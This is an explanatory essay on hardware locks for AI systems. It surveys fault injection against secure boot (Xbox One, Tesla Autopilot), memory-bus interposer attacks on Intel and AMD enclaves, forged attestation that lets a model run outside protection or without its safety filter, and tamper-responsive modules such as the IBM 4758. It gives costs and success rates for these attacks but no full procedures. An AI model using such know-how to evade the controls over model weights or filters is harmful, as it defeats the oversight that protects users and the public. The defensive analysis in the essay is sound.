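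In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data before they trained their models, which left less knowledge for retraining to restore. These models withstood much more retraining than models with safeguards added at the end, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This approach is harder to apply to a household robot, because the robot has to know how to grip, lift and push, and it would use the same skills to hurt somebody.

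A lock on the original robot might still help keep the altered copy of the model from running there. If the robot's secure boot also checks the weights, the person would have to break the signature check or run the copy on another machine.

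## Locked processors and induced errors

Fault injection can get a program past a signature check without a forged signature or a bug in the code. The attacker disturbs the chip while it starts up, and occasionally the chip makes an error that lets the program run. Researchers have used this method to break into the computer that drives a Tesla and the Xbox One, whose boot code apparently has no bugs.

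### The decision at the end of a check

To check the signature on a new program, a locked processor first computes the program's fingerprint, a fixed-length number that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. If the signature matches the fingerprint, the processor jumps to the program's first instruction. Otherwise it jumps to code that stops the machine.

A signature check ends in a yes or a no, and the processor acts on the answer with very few instructions, typically one that compares two values and another that jumps if they differ. If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, it continues as though the signature were valid. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a guide for engineers who assess vehicle security, points out that a single fault is enough if it hits a decision on which other protections depend, such as secure boot or the approval of an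 update.

### Why a chip makes mistakes

A chip represents 0 and 1 as low and high voltages. At each tick of its clock it stores the current values, and its circuits must work out the new ones before the next tick. Designers choose a clock speed that leaves enough time for the slowest signal. If the supply voltage drops briefly, the circuits switch more slowly, and the chip may store a wrong value because the next tick comes before they have finished. *SoK*, a beginner's survey of fault injection (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares a circuit in this state to a ball on top of a hill, which will roll down one side or the other, but nobody can tell which.

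An error in a number changes the result of a calculation, while an error in an instruction can turn it into a different instruction. If the new instruction does nothing useful, the processor in effect skips the original.

Such errors also happen naturally. Liu and colleagues mention an election in which a cosmic ray added 4,096 votes to the count. That is 2 to the power of 12, the amount a single flipped bit in the right place would add. An attacker tries to cause the same kind of error at a chosen moment. This idea dates to at least 1997, when a theoretical paper showed that hardware faults could break an encryption system.

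Disturbing the supply voltage is one of the cheapest ways to induce errors in a chip. In their survey, Liu and colleagues price tools for disturbing a chip's voltage or clock at $50 to $600, and cite an experiment in which 1.4% of attempts worked. Electromagnetic pulses affect a smaller part of the chip. Liu and colleagues price the equipment for them at $4,000 or more, though Breier and Hou give a starting price of a few hundred dollars. A laser can change a chosen bit almost every time, but a precise one can cost over $50,000, and the attacker first has to remove the chip's packaging. These success rates come from different experiments on different chips, so they are a poor guide to how often an attack on any particular lock would work.

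An attacker can induce some faults without physical access. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same row of memory over and over until neighbouring cells leak charge and change their contents. Some processors also let software adjust their voltage and clock speed, which researchers have used to induce errors. A hardware lock is therefore safer if no software on the machine can control the power supply of the chip that enforces it. According to Breier and Hou, researchers have mostly shown these effects on platforms other than the small processors in vehicles.

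### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real device. Suppose a disturbance gets a processor past its check once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes ten seconds because the machine has to restart. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success within n attempts is therefore

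1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. The attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000, which take about 2.8 hours and can run unattended.

If the attacker needs two independent errors during the same start-up, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of getting both is 1 in 1,000,000, and the average time rises to about 116 days. Ten machines running in parallel would cut the wait for the first success to about 12 days. Running machines in parallel helps someone who wants a copy of an AI model that is the same in every robot, but not a thief who has to unlock one particular robot.

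The time per attempt matters as much as the odds. If the machine could restart in a tenth of a second, the 116 days would shrink to 28 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker already knows when to disturb the chip and how strongly. Breier and Hou write that working this out for the first time takes weeks or months.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to check more than once. In the example, a second check lengthens the attack from under three hours to almost four months. But the extra check also uses more boot memory, slows the start-up and gives the programmers another place to make a mistake. They also have to make sure that their compiler, the program that translates their code for the chip, keeps the second check, because compilers tend to delete one that looks unnecessary. The second check adds little if one long disturbance can defeat both, because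 the errors are then not independent.

A more expensive version is lockstep, in which two processors run the same instructions and the chip stops if their results differ. Many cars use lockstep chips for safety. Yet Breier and Hou report that fault injection has worked even on lockstep chips certified to the highest automotive safety level. Engineers designed these chips to catch accidental failures, which rarely affect both processors in the same way. An attacker may be able to produce matching errors in both by disturbing their shared power supply. Running one processor slightly behind the other makes this harder.

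Random delays instead make the attack harder to time. If the vital instruction could run at any of 100 moments, a disturbance at a fixed moment will usually miss it. In the example, each attempt's chance of success falls to 1 in 100,000, and the average time to succeed rises to about 12 days. The delays also make the machine slower to start and faults harder for engineers to reproduce. An attacker may be able to cancel out the delay by using a side channel, a physical trace of a computation such as the chip's power use, to detect when the check is about to begin.

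Voltage sensors can detect the disturbance, but their value depends on how the chip responds. If a sensor detects nine out of ten disturbances, including nine out of ten of those that would have succeeded, and the chip restarts each time, the attacker's chance of success per attempt drops to 1 in 10,000. Success still takes only 28 hours on average. If the chip instead disables itself permanently after ten alarms, the attacker gets about eleven attempts per machine and would use up about 900 machines on average. But a failing battery might also set off ten alarms and permanently disable a robot that no one has attacked.

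### The Xbox One

Microsoft used most of these defences in the Xbox One, which it released in November 2013. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the console's security, Chen (2019) said that nearly every games console since the first Atari had been designed to prevent piracy, and that people had modified every one of them to allow it. Piracy was a serious threat because manufacturers sold consoles below cost and made their money on games.

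Chen's team trusted only the main chip, because its circuits were so small that altering them would cost far more than free games were worth. An owner could replace any other part with something that imitated it, so the team treated everything the chip read from flash memory, the hard drive and even working memory as potentially false. 3mdeb reported that each secret key was available only during the start-up stage that needed it, and that the chip re-encrypted games before placing them in working memory. The team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, and didn't try to stop every possible attack.

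Microsoft could also replace all the software except the boot code of the security processor, which sits inside the main chip. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), which carries the abstract of the talk that announced the break, explains that breaking one version of the system didn't let an attacker decrypt later versions.

This boot code has only about 19 kilobytes of instructions. Mike Hearn, who summarised the talk in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, writes that someone had to recover the code by examining the chip under an electron microscope, and that it had no bugs. It includes random delays and a running check for skipped steps. Microsoft also ran parts of the start-up with restricted privileges to limit the damage from an error in them.

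In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which needs two errors in one start-up. The first makes the processor skip the code that turns on memory protection, the hardware that keeps parts of the boot process separate. The second happens while the processor is copying data that the attacker can alter, and makes it run some of that data as a program. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each error a success rate of about 1%, or 1 in 10,000 for the pair. At ten seconds per attempt, as in the earlier example, the attack would take an average of 28 hours to succeed. But finding the right timing took millions of runs, because Gaasedelen couldn't observe the processor directly and had to infer what it was doing from side channels.

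The attacker takes control before the processor verifies the next program, and neither error affects a signature check. The two separate signatures Microsoft used to protect that program therefore made no difference.

Gaasedelen could then run unsigned code at every level of the console and decrypt its firmware and games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. The Xbox One's boot code is read-only, like that of the iPhone and the Switch, so Microsoft can't repair it with an update. Hearn notes that Microsoft's servers could still recognise 2013 consoles when they connect, so the company could treat them differently online.

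According to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*, the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later One S and One X or the newer Series consoles. Microsoft seems to have expected something like it. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of slides from a Microsoft security manager, lists protection against this type of attack among the One X's features. The slides also quote an old rule that a computer is no longer yours once a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it, and add, "We aspire to do more."

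### Whether twelve years counts as success

The Xbox One's security succeeded by Microsoft's own standard. It was meant to protect game sales, and commenters in crtasm's thread point out that Microsoft stopped making the console in 2020. TechSpot also considers the practical threat to the company limited, because newer systems have largely replaced the Xbox One. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* says people considered the rival PlayStation 4, released the same year as the Xbox One, jailbroken by 2016. But Chen described both consoles as uncracked in the 2019 talk, apparently counting only attacks that enabled piracy or cheating.

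Before Bliss, a software exploit had already got into the part of the Xbox One's system that runs games, and other people had extracted decrypted games. One of the exploit's developers, who posts as landr0id, doesn't consider it a proper hack of the console because it never reached the host operating system underneath.

The twelve years may also overstate how hard the console was to break, because an unknown part of that time may reflect a lack of interest in breaking it. Since 2016, Microsoft had let people pay for a developer mode in which they could install their own apps and emulators, and Kotaku suggests this removed much of the motive to attack the console. The PlayStation 4 also sold twice as many units, so more people might have wanted to modify one.

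A household robot would need a stricter standard. Microsoft could tolerate losing some sales when the lock on its 2013 console was broken in 2026, because few people were buying new games for it by then. A robot of the same age might still be lifting heavy things around children, and its manufacturer would have no way to repair the lock. Even one robot without its safety limits could injure someone. I think the Xbox One's lock succeeded at protecting game sales, but it isn't evidence that a lock can hold for as long as people keep using the machine.

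Newer consoles have stronger defences against induced errors. A commenter in the same thread says that Nintendo's Switch 2 uses lockstep in two of its security processors. Lockstep doesn't protect against mistakes in software, though. In October 2026, Doolan reported in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that someone had apparently broken into the console without touching its hardware, and later added that Nintendo seemed to have fixed the flaw with an update. If both reports are right, owners were exposed to this easier attack for only a few weeks.

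### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, runs machine-learning models on a computer in the car, and the car's owner can keep that computer indefinitely. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed that a brief drop in voltage could give them full control of the computer. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reported that three doctoral students had bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools.

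According to the abstract of Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the researchers could extract any code and user data they wanted. They also obtained the unique key that Tesla's servers use to recognise each computer. Competitors could use the information to copy a significant part of the system, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*.

The most relevant result for AI safety is that the researchers found and activated "Elon mode", a hidden setting that lets the car drive without the driver regularly having to put their hands on the wheel. Tesla enforced the hands-on-wheel requirement for ordinary drivers in software, and secure boot was supposed to stop them from changing that software. The researchers could remove the requirement without retraining the driving models or understanding their weights, because Tesla had already built in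 a way to turn it off. A robot manufacturer that leaves an unrestricted mode in its software for its own engineers would be taking the same risk.

SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* reported that the board also contained a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner of the car had deleted. The lock had protected that owner's privacy, and breaking it exposed the video to whoever bought the scrap. But the same lock can keep crash investigators from camera recordings they need, which was one of the researchers' reasons for attacking it.

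Aussiedlerbote reported that the attack isn't practical outside a laboratory, so a stranger is unlikely to use it on a parked Tesla, but an owner has fewer obstacles. The induced error disappears when the computer restarts, but its effects can last. VicOne's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Features via Firmware Patching and Voltage Glitching* explains this for the team's earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system, which unlocked paid features such as heated seats. The attacker has to repeat the voltage drop at every restart to keep running altered firmware, but some changed settings can remain without it.

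Members of the team later attacked Hardware 4, the next version of the Autopilot computer. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on one chip, or about 1 in 206. At about 33 attempts per second, the experiment took half an hour and the attack succeeded roughly every six seconds. If Tesla had required two independent errors with the same odds, the average time to succeed would have risen only to about 21 minutes. A second check gives little protection when the attacker can try so quickly, unless the chip also enforces a wait between attempts.

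Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defences against the attack in Hardware 4. Tesla may not have had time to add any, since it introduced this computer in 2023, the year the team presented its first results. Tesla encrypts the AI model's weights, and the decrypted weights never leave a protected area of memory. But the decryption key passes through another processor's ordinary memory, where the researchers could get it. A more basic key, which the chip keeps out of ordinary memory, appeared to be safe.

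Carmakers may also underestimate such attacks because of how they rate them. The international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, gives three example methods for rating an attack's feasibility. Breier and Hou show that two of them automatically rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low". Getting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port then receives the same rating as getting a key out of a security chip that has passed an evaluation. The third method can give an electromagnetic attack on a start-up check any of its four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether the technique has already been published.

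They also examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven used a debugging, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. A carmaker that focuses mainly on stronger encryption may therefore leave the easier routes open.

The standard rates harm to road users. Breier and Hou argue that the analysis should include owners who attack their own cars, because an owner who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor also endangers everyone else on the road.

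## Secret keys inside a machine someone else holds

The Berlin researchers who broke into Tesla's Autopilot computer also obtained the key that Tesla's servers use to identify it, so another machine could in principle have posed as that car. Many locks depend on a secret like this, and they fail once the person holding the machine learns it, even if the hardware and software are unaltered.

Some locks need no secret key. An iPhone's boot code, for example, just checks signatures, which takes only a public key. But a device that has to prove something about itself must make signatures, so it needs a secret key inside it.

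### Proof from a distance

Suppose a company wants to run its AI model on a rented server, together with a filter program that blocks dangerous requests. To check that the server will run the filter, the company first sends it a random number. The server's processor signs this number along with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the company checks the signature using a certificate from the processor's manufacturer. The random number stops the server's owner from reusing an old signature. If the signature is valid and the number and fingerprint match what the company expects, it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

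The owner has the processor but must never learn its signing key, because an owner with the key could leave out the filter and sign a statement that the filter was running.

Servers protect such keys in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of the processor that shields programs and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves let one company run the chip while the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, people have used enclaves to train private AI models and to protect encrypted chats.

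### How a computation gives away its key

A side channel, such as a chip's power use, can reveal a key to an attacker who only measures the chip. Unlike fault injection, this doesn't require making the chip malfunction. Suppose a simple signing program works through its secret key one bit at a time. For a 0 it squares a number, and for a 1 it squares the number and then does an extra multiplication. The multiplication takes more time and power, so the key 1011 appears in the chip's power use as a long step, a short step, and two more long steps.

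Programmers can prevent this by writing constant-time code, which takes the same steps whatever the key is, but other side channels may remain. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google showed that a malicious cloud operator with no extra hardware could infer private data from how a TDX virtual machine used shared parts of the processor. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that programs can avoid the problem by following its guidance on side channels.

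An attacker can also listen on the wires between the processor and its memory. An enclave's data doesn't all fit on the processor, so the processor encrypts it and sends it to separate memory modules. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) that the memory addresses still travelled unencrypted, so an attacker could see which parts of memory a program used and when, but not what they contained.

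### A dictionary of encrypted values

The contents can leak too if the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose a signing program uses its secret key two bits at a time. Each pair of bits selects one of four numbers, and the program writes that number to a fixed address in memory. Someone watching the memory wires sees only encrypted values, which we can call K, T, B and R.

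If the observer can watch the program once while it handles bits they already know, they can compile a dictionary for that address:

| Encrypted value | Bits |
|---|---|
| K | 00 |
| T | 01 |
| B | 10 |
| R | 11 |

Later the program signs something with its real key, and the observer sees T, B, R, T, so the key is 01101101. The observer has read it without breaking the encryption or learning the memory's encryption key. The program's code was constant-time, taking the same steps for every pair of bits, but that didn't prevent the leak.

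This works on real servers because Intel and AMD encrypt memory in this repeatable way. Intel's processors encrypt each 16-byte block separately (Intel, 2026). A block can hold any of 2^128 values, far too many for a dictionary, so the observer needs a block with only a few likely values. They also need to see the memory repeatedly, so a thief who takes one snapshot of the encrypted data can't match values this way.

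In the server version of SGX, all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, according to Intel's design paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025). A dictionary compiled while one enclave used an address should therefore still work when another enclave uses that address.

An earlier version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance.

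Programs on today's servers can protect themselves by adding random data to each block of memory. Intel warns that adding it once only makes the attacker's dictionary larger, so the random data has to change with every write. If it filled half of each block, the protected data would need twice as much memory.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, use dictionaries. The third, Battering RAM, interferes with the memory directly.

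Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeats both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as unprotected. On Intel servers, the researchers could read and change anything in SGX's protected memory. KU Leuven says the device costs under 50 euros and that someone with limited physical access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used equipment costing $10, according to SecurityWeek, but Intel and AMD stopped it with software updates.

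WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that it extracts cryptographic keys directly from that traffic. According to Intel (2025), both attacks can reach SGX's attestation keys. Intel's third-generation Xeon processors are affected.

Largely the same group then extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. It works on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel's own *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating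 system, which an owner normally has. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report that Schneier quotes.

Chuang and colleagues took an Intel server with every security update installed and recovered the key that certifies its attestations by observing just one signing operation. On AMD's servers, they recovered signing keys from constant-time code running in a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to keep malicious software from seeing encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone who taps the wires.

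### AI servers that only appear protected

A customer who checks an Intel attestation follows a chain of signatures. Intel signs a certificate for a key in the processor, that key signs an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report about the software. Chuang and colleagues stole the key in the processor, so they could sign an attestation key they had made themselves. They could then use it to sign any report they liked, on any computer, without an enclave.

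This also let Chuang and colleagues defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends the enclave to the GPUs that run AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it protects a model's weights, users' prompts and the model's answers. A customer checks two documents, an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to steal a key from Nvidia. In one test, a program for chatting with a language model passed the checks while running outside any enclave.

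An operator who did this secretly could read conversations that users believed were private. They could also collect the weights from the company in the earlier example, then run the model without its filter or retrain it.

Better encryption inside the GPU wouldn't prevent this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts it. But a company that trusts the forged report sends its weights to a machine that needn't have this protection turned on.

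### One opened chip and all the others

Suppose a network has 10,000 servers, and customers accept any server with a valid Intel report. If an attacker extracts the key from one server, the data on the other 9,999 is still protected. But the attacker can connect any number of unprotected computers to the network and sign reports for them with the stolen key. A customer who sees only a valid report can't tell whether it came from a protected server.

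The damage is worse if the machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, stores the same master key in the enclave of every computer that runs it. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed private data across the whole network.

The standard remedy for a stolen key is to revoke it. The manufacturer adds the key's certificate to a public list, and anyone who checks the list rejects reports that depend on that key. An honest owner of a revoked chip can no longer attest either.

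Revocation works only if the manufacturer finds out about the theft. Researchers disclose their attacks, but a criminal wouldn't, and reports made with the stolen key look valid. An attacker whose key is revoked can buy another processor and repeat the attack with the same equipment. The manufacturer could instead revoke every chip with the same weakness, but this would cut off all the honest customers who use them.

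Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a procedure for flaws that an update can repair. Intel releases repaired components, owners install them, and customers can then use attestation to check for the new version. The procedure doesn't help with TEE.fail, because Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

AMD's attestation keys change when the owner updates the firmware, so a key stolen under an old version shouldn't pass for the new one. But each processor derives these keys from a permanent seed, and a thief with the seed could presumably calculate the key for each new version too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a way to extract the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone.

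### Whether enclaves should withstand their owners

Intel and AMD both responded that such physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker, and no protection against someone who alters the data or replays old data. It pointed out that its design paper had stated this in 2021, and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD also referred to its published threat model. It ruled out a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

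Schneier answers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the company running the server, and that company can open the case at any time.

The manufacturers are right that they published the limits in advance, but they have also encouraged customers to expect more. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (February 2026), Valamehr wrote for Intel that TDX aims to protect sensitive work "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". (A hypervisor is the program that runs a server's virtual machines.) A data centre's insiders include the people who replace its memory modules, though Intel could say that it means insiders who attack through software.

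Many customers have also used enclaves in ways the manufacturers didn't intend. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server in any location if it has a valid attestation. Some of these networks had argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, but the equipment now costs less than $1,000.

Whether a manufacturer treats an attack as out of scope may also depend on whether it can fix the flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD again places it outside the threat model, but released fixes for it in December 2025. The attack involved the firmware of AMD's security processor, which can be updated.

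Enclaves remain useful to a customer who trusts the cloud company's staff and mainly fears hackers, but they are much less useful for locking an AI system when whoever holds the machine wants to remove the lock.

### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

Intel describes the limits more plainly in its technical paper, released in November 2025 and revised in April 2026, than in its replies to the researchers. In a table on physical attacks, it rates confidentiality protection as "partial" and protection against replayed data as absent, even in TDX's stronger optional mode, which checks whether anyone has altered the memory.

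In September 2026, an attack called DDRop exploited the missing protection against replay. Its interposer drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old value as if it were current. For example, if a protected program replaces "test mode on" with "test mode off" but the interposer drops that write, the memory still holds a correctly encrypted "test mode on", which the program will read as the current setting.

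In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the cost of parts for one device at $159. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

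On TDX in its default mode, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings. They also made their own virtual machine falsely attest that it had started with trusted software. This second attack works in the stronger mode too, and it doesn't require a stolen key because the processor signs the false report with its genuine one. The manufacturer would have no leaked key to look for, but it could revoke the processor's certificate if it learned which machine was involved.

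Some of the year's attacks needed no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets whoever controls an AMD server read protected virtual machines and forge valid attestation reports. Manufacturers do treat software attacks as their responsibility. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a CVE number and a schedule of fixes for a different flaw, which let an administrator misdirect traffic inside some Zen 5 servers.

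Intel is also retiring SGX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reported in October that the Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company favours TDX. The change won't by itself solve the memory problem, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

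For now, the main response is to check who has the machine. Each processor has a unique identity number. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for every processor in its own guarded buildings, and a customer accepts an attestation only if the processor's number matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from a processor in someone's garage fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor's number. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate at once, without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel has a similar scheme, and AMD offers one to cloud companies.

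Checking the processor may also help with a weakness in how customers connect to enclaves. A customer can check a legitimate server but end up sending encrypted data to a malicious one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

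These certificates again require trust in whoever runs the building, which enclaves were meant to make unnecessary. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might, including technicians, anyone who handles a server in transit, and authorities who can legally demand access. If any of them installed an interposer, the processor's identity number would stay the same, so the server would still pass the check.

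## Devices built to resist the person holding them

An ordinary server can't detect that someone has opened its case and put a circuit board under a memory module. Some machines can detect such tampering and respond by erasing their secrets or destroying themselves. Banks, television companies and the US military have relied on tamper protection for decades, so there is a long record of how well it works against people with physical access to the machine.

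### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes physical interference difficult, for example by sealing a circuit in hard epoxy. It relies on the attacker running out of time, money or skill before getting through.

Tamper evidence makes interference leave traces, such as a broken seal. It works only if someone inspects the device, knows what to look for and reports it honestly. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, IBM engineers Smith and Weingart (1998) explain that they didn't rely on tamper evidence because they feared someone could open a device, modify it and put it back together well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacks the device probably can't examine it properly, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill to examine it, but may not want to be liable for a wrong verdict.

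Tamper response makes a device erase its secrets or disable itself when it senses interference. It works without an inspector, but it requires a sensor that detects the attack and a power supply that keeps working after the device is stolen and unplugged.

These methods work best together. Smith and Weingart used resistance mainly to make it hard to get in without setting off the sensors.

### The IBM 4758

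The IBM 4758 went on sale in August 1997. It is a card that plugs into a server, and banks used it to protect the cryptographic keys that secure customers' PINs. The card contains a small but complete computer, so programs can use the keys without the keys leaving the card.

The outermost sensor is a mesh. IBM folded flexible sheets covered with fine conducting lines around the circuit board, like gift wrap. A monitoring circuit detects any break, short circuit or change in conductivity. The card connects to the server through a thin, flat cable that comes out between the folds, because a standard connector would have left a hole in the mesh.

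IBM then embedded the package in a solid material, a process called potting. The lines in the mesh aren't metal and closely resemble the potting, so an attacker who cuts into it has trouble finding the lines and will probably damage them. An earlier IBM design used metal wire in epoxy and was easier to defeat. Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* that an attacker could slowly wear the epoxy away until the wires showed, and then bypass them.

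The card keeps its secrets in memory that needs constant power. When the card is unplugged, a small battery powers both the memory and the tamper sensors, so the sensors work all the time. If a sensor detects tampering, a circuit erases the memory by connecting its power supply to ground, without involving the processor. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, write that a software response would be too slow and unreliable.

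The card also has flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. IBM couldn't guarantee enough power to erase it during an attack, so the card can encrypt secret data before storing it there. The key is in the battery-backed memory, and erasing it makes all the encrypted data unreadable.

Other sensors protect the erasure. Below about −20°C, memory of this type can keep its contents for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. An attacker could freeze the card, cut through the mesh and reach the memory while the keys were still there. The 4758 therefore erases its keys as soon as the temperature drops below a set limit. Ionising radiation can also make memory keep its contents, so the card has a radiation sensor too.

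Storing the same keys for years can have a similar effect. Anderson describes an older security module that had used the same master keys for that long. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4758 avoids this by regularly inverting the bits it stores. It also has metal shielding and a filtered power supply to reduce side channels.

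Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the world's first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US standard of the time. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it from 2000 to 2005 but never worked out how to break the hardware. No console, car computer or server in the earlier sections has a comparable record, though a government laboratory might have succeeded where they failed.

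### An attack that never touched the mesh

Anderson and his student Mike Bond did break the software that most banks ran on the card, IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture. They found that a series of permitted commands could make it reveal keys.

One flaw was in a rule meant to prevent fraud. When two banks share an important key, they split it into three parts and send each by a different courier. At the other end, three officers each enter one part and the card combines them, so no officer learns the whole key. But any one of them can change their own part, which changes the final key in a way they can predict.

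In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond used this flaw to create thousands of keys on the card. They didn't know any of the keys, but they knew how each one differed from the others, so finding one would give them the rest.

The keys were for an encryption method called DES, which has 2^56 possible keys. Clayton and Bond tested about 33 million keys per second on a circuit board that cost $995. At that rate, trying every key takes about 69 years, so finding one particular key would take about 35 years on average. But they were looking for any one of 16,384 keys, which cut the average wait to

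69 years ÷ 16,384 ≈ 37 hours.

The attack needed two such searches. According to the web page *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a dishonest insider needed about 20 minutes with the card and about two days of searching afterwards. The insider could then decrypt the bank's most valuable keys, including the one used to calculate customers' PINs. IBM released a fix in February 2002 that stops the person who checks a key from also changing it.

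The mesh, the potting and the sensors all worked as designed, but they could not stop an attack that used ordinary commands. Other manufacturers have had the same problem. Anderson reports that in 2019 two researchers found a software flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them install their own firmware and download all its secrets. If a robot's unlocking key is in a sealed module, the manufacturer has to check every command the module accepts as carefully as it checks the seal.

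### What the highest certificate requires

The current US standard is FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019 and takes most of its requirements from an international standard, ISO 19790. At the highest level, Level 4, a device needs an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases any unprotected secrets. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures, include defences against fault injection, and require more than one kind of proof of identity from its operators.

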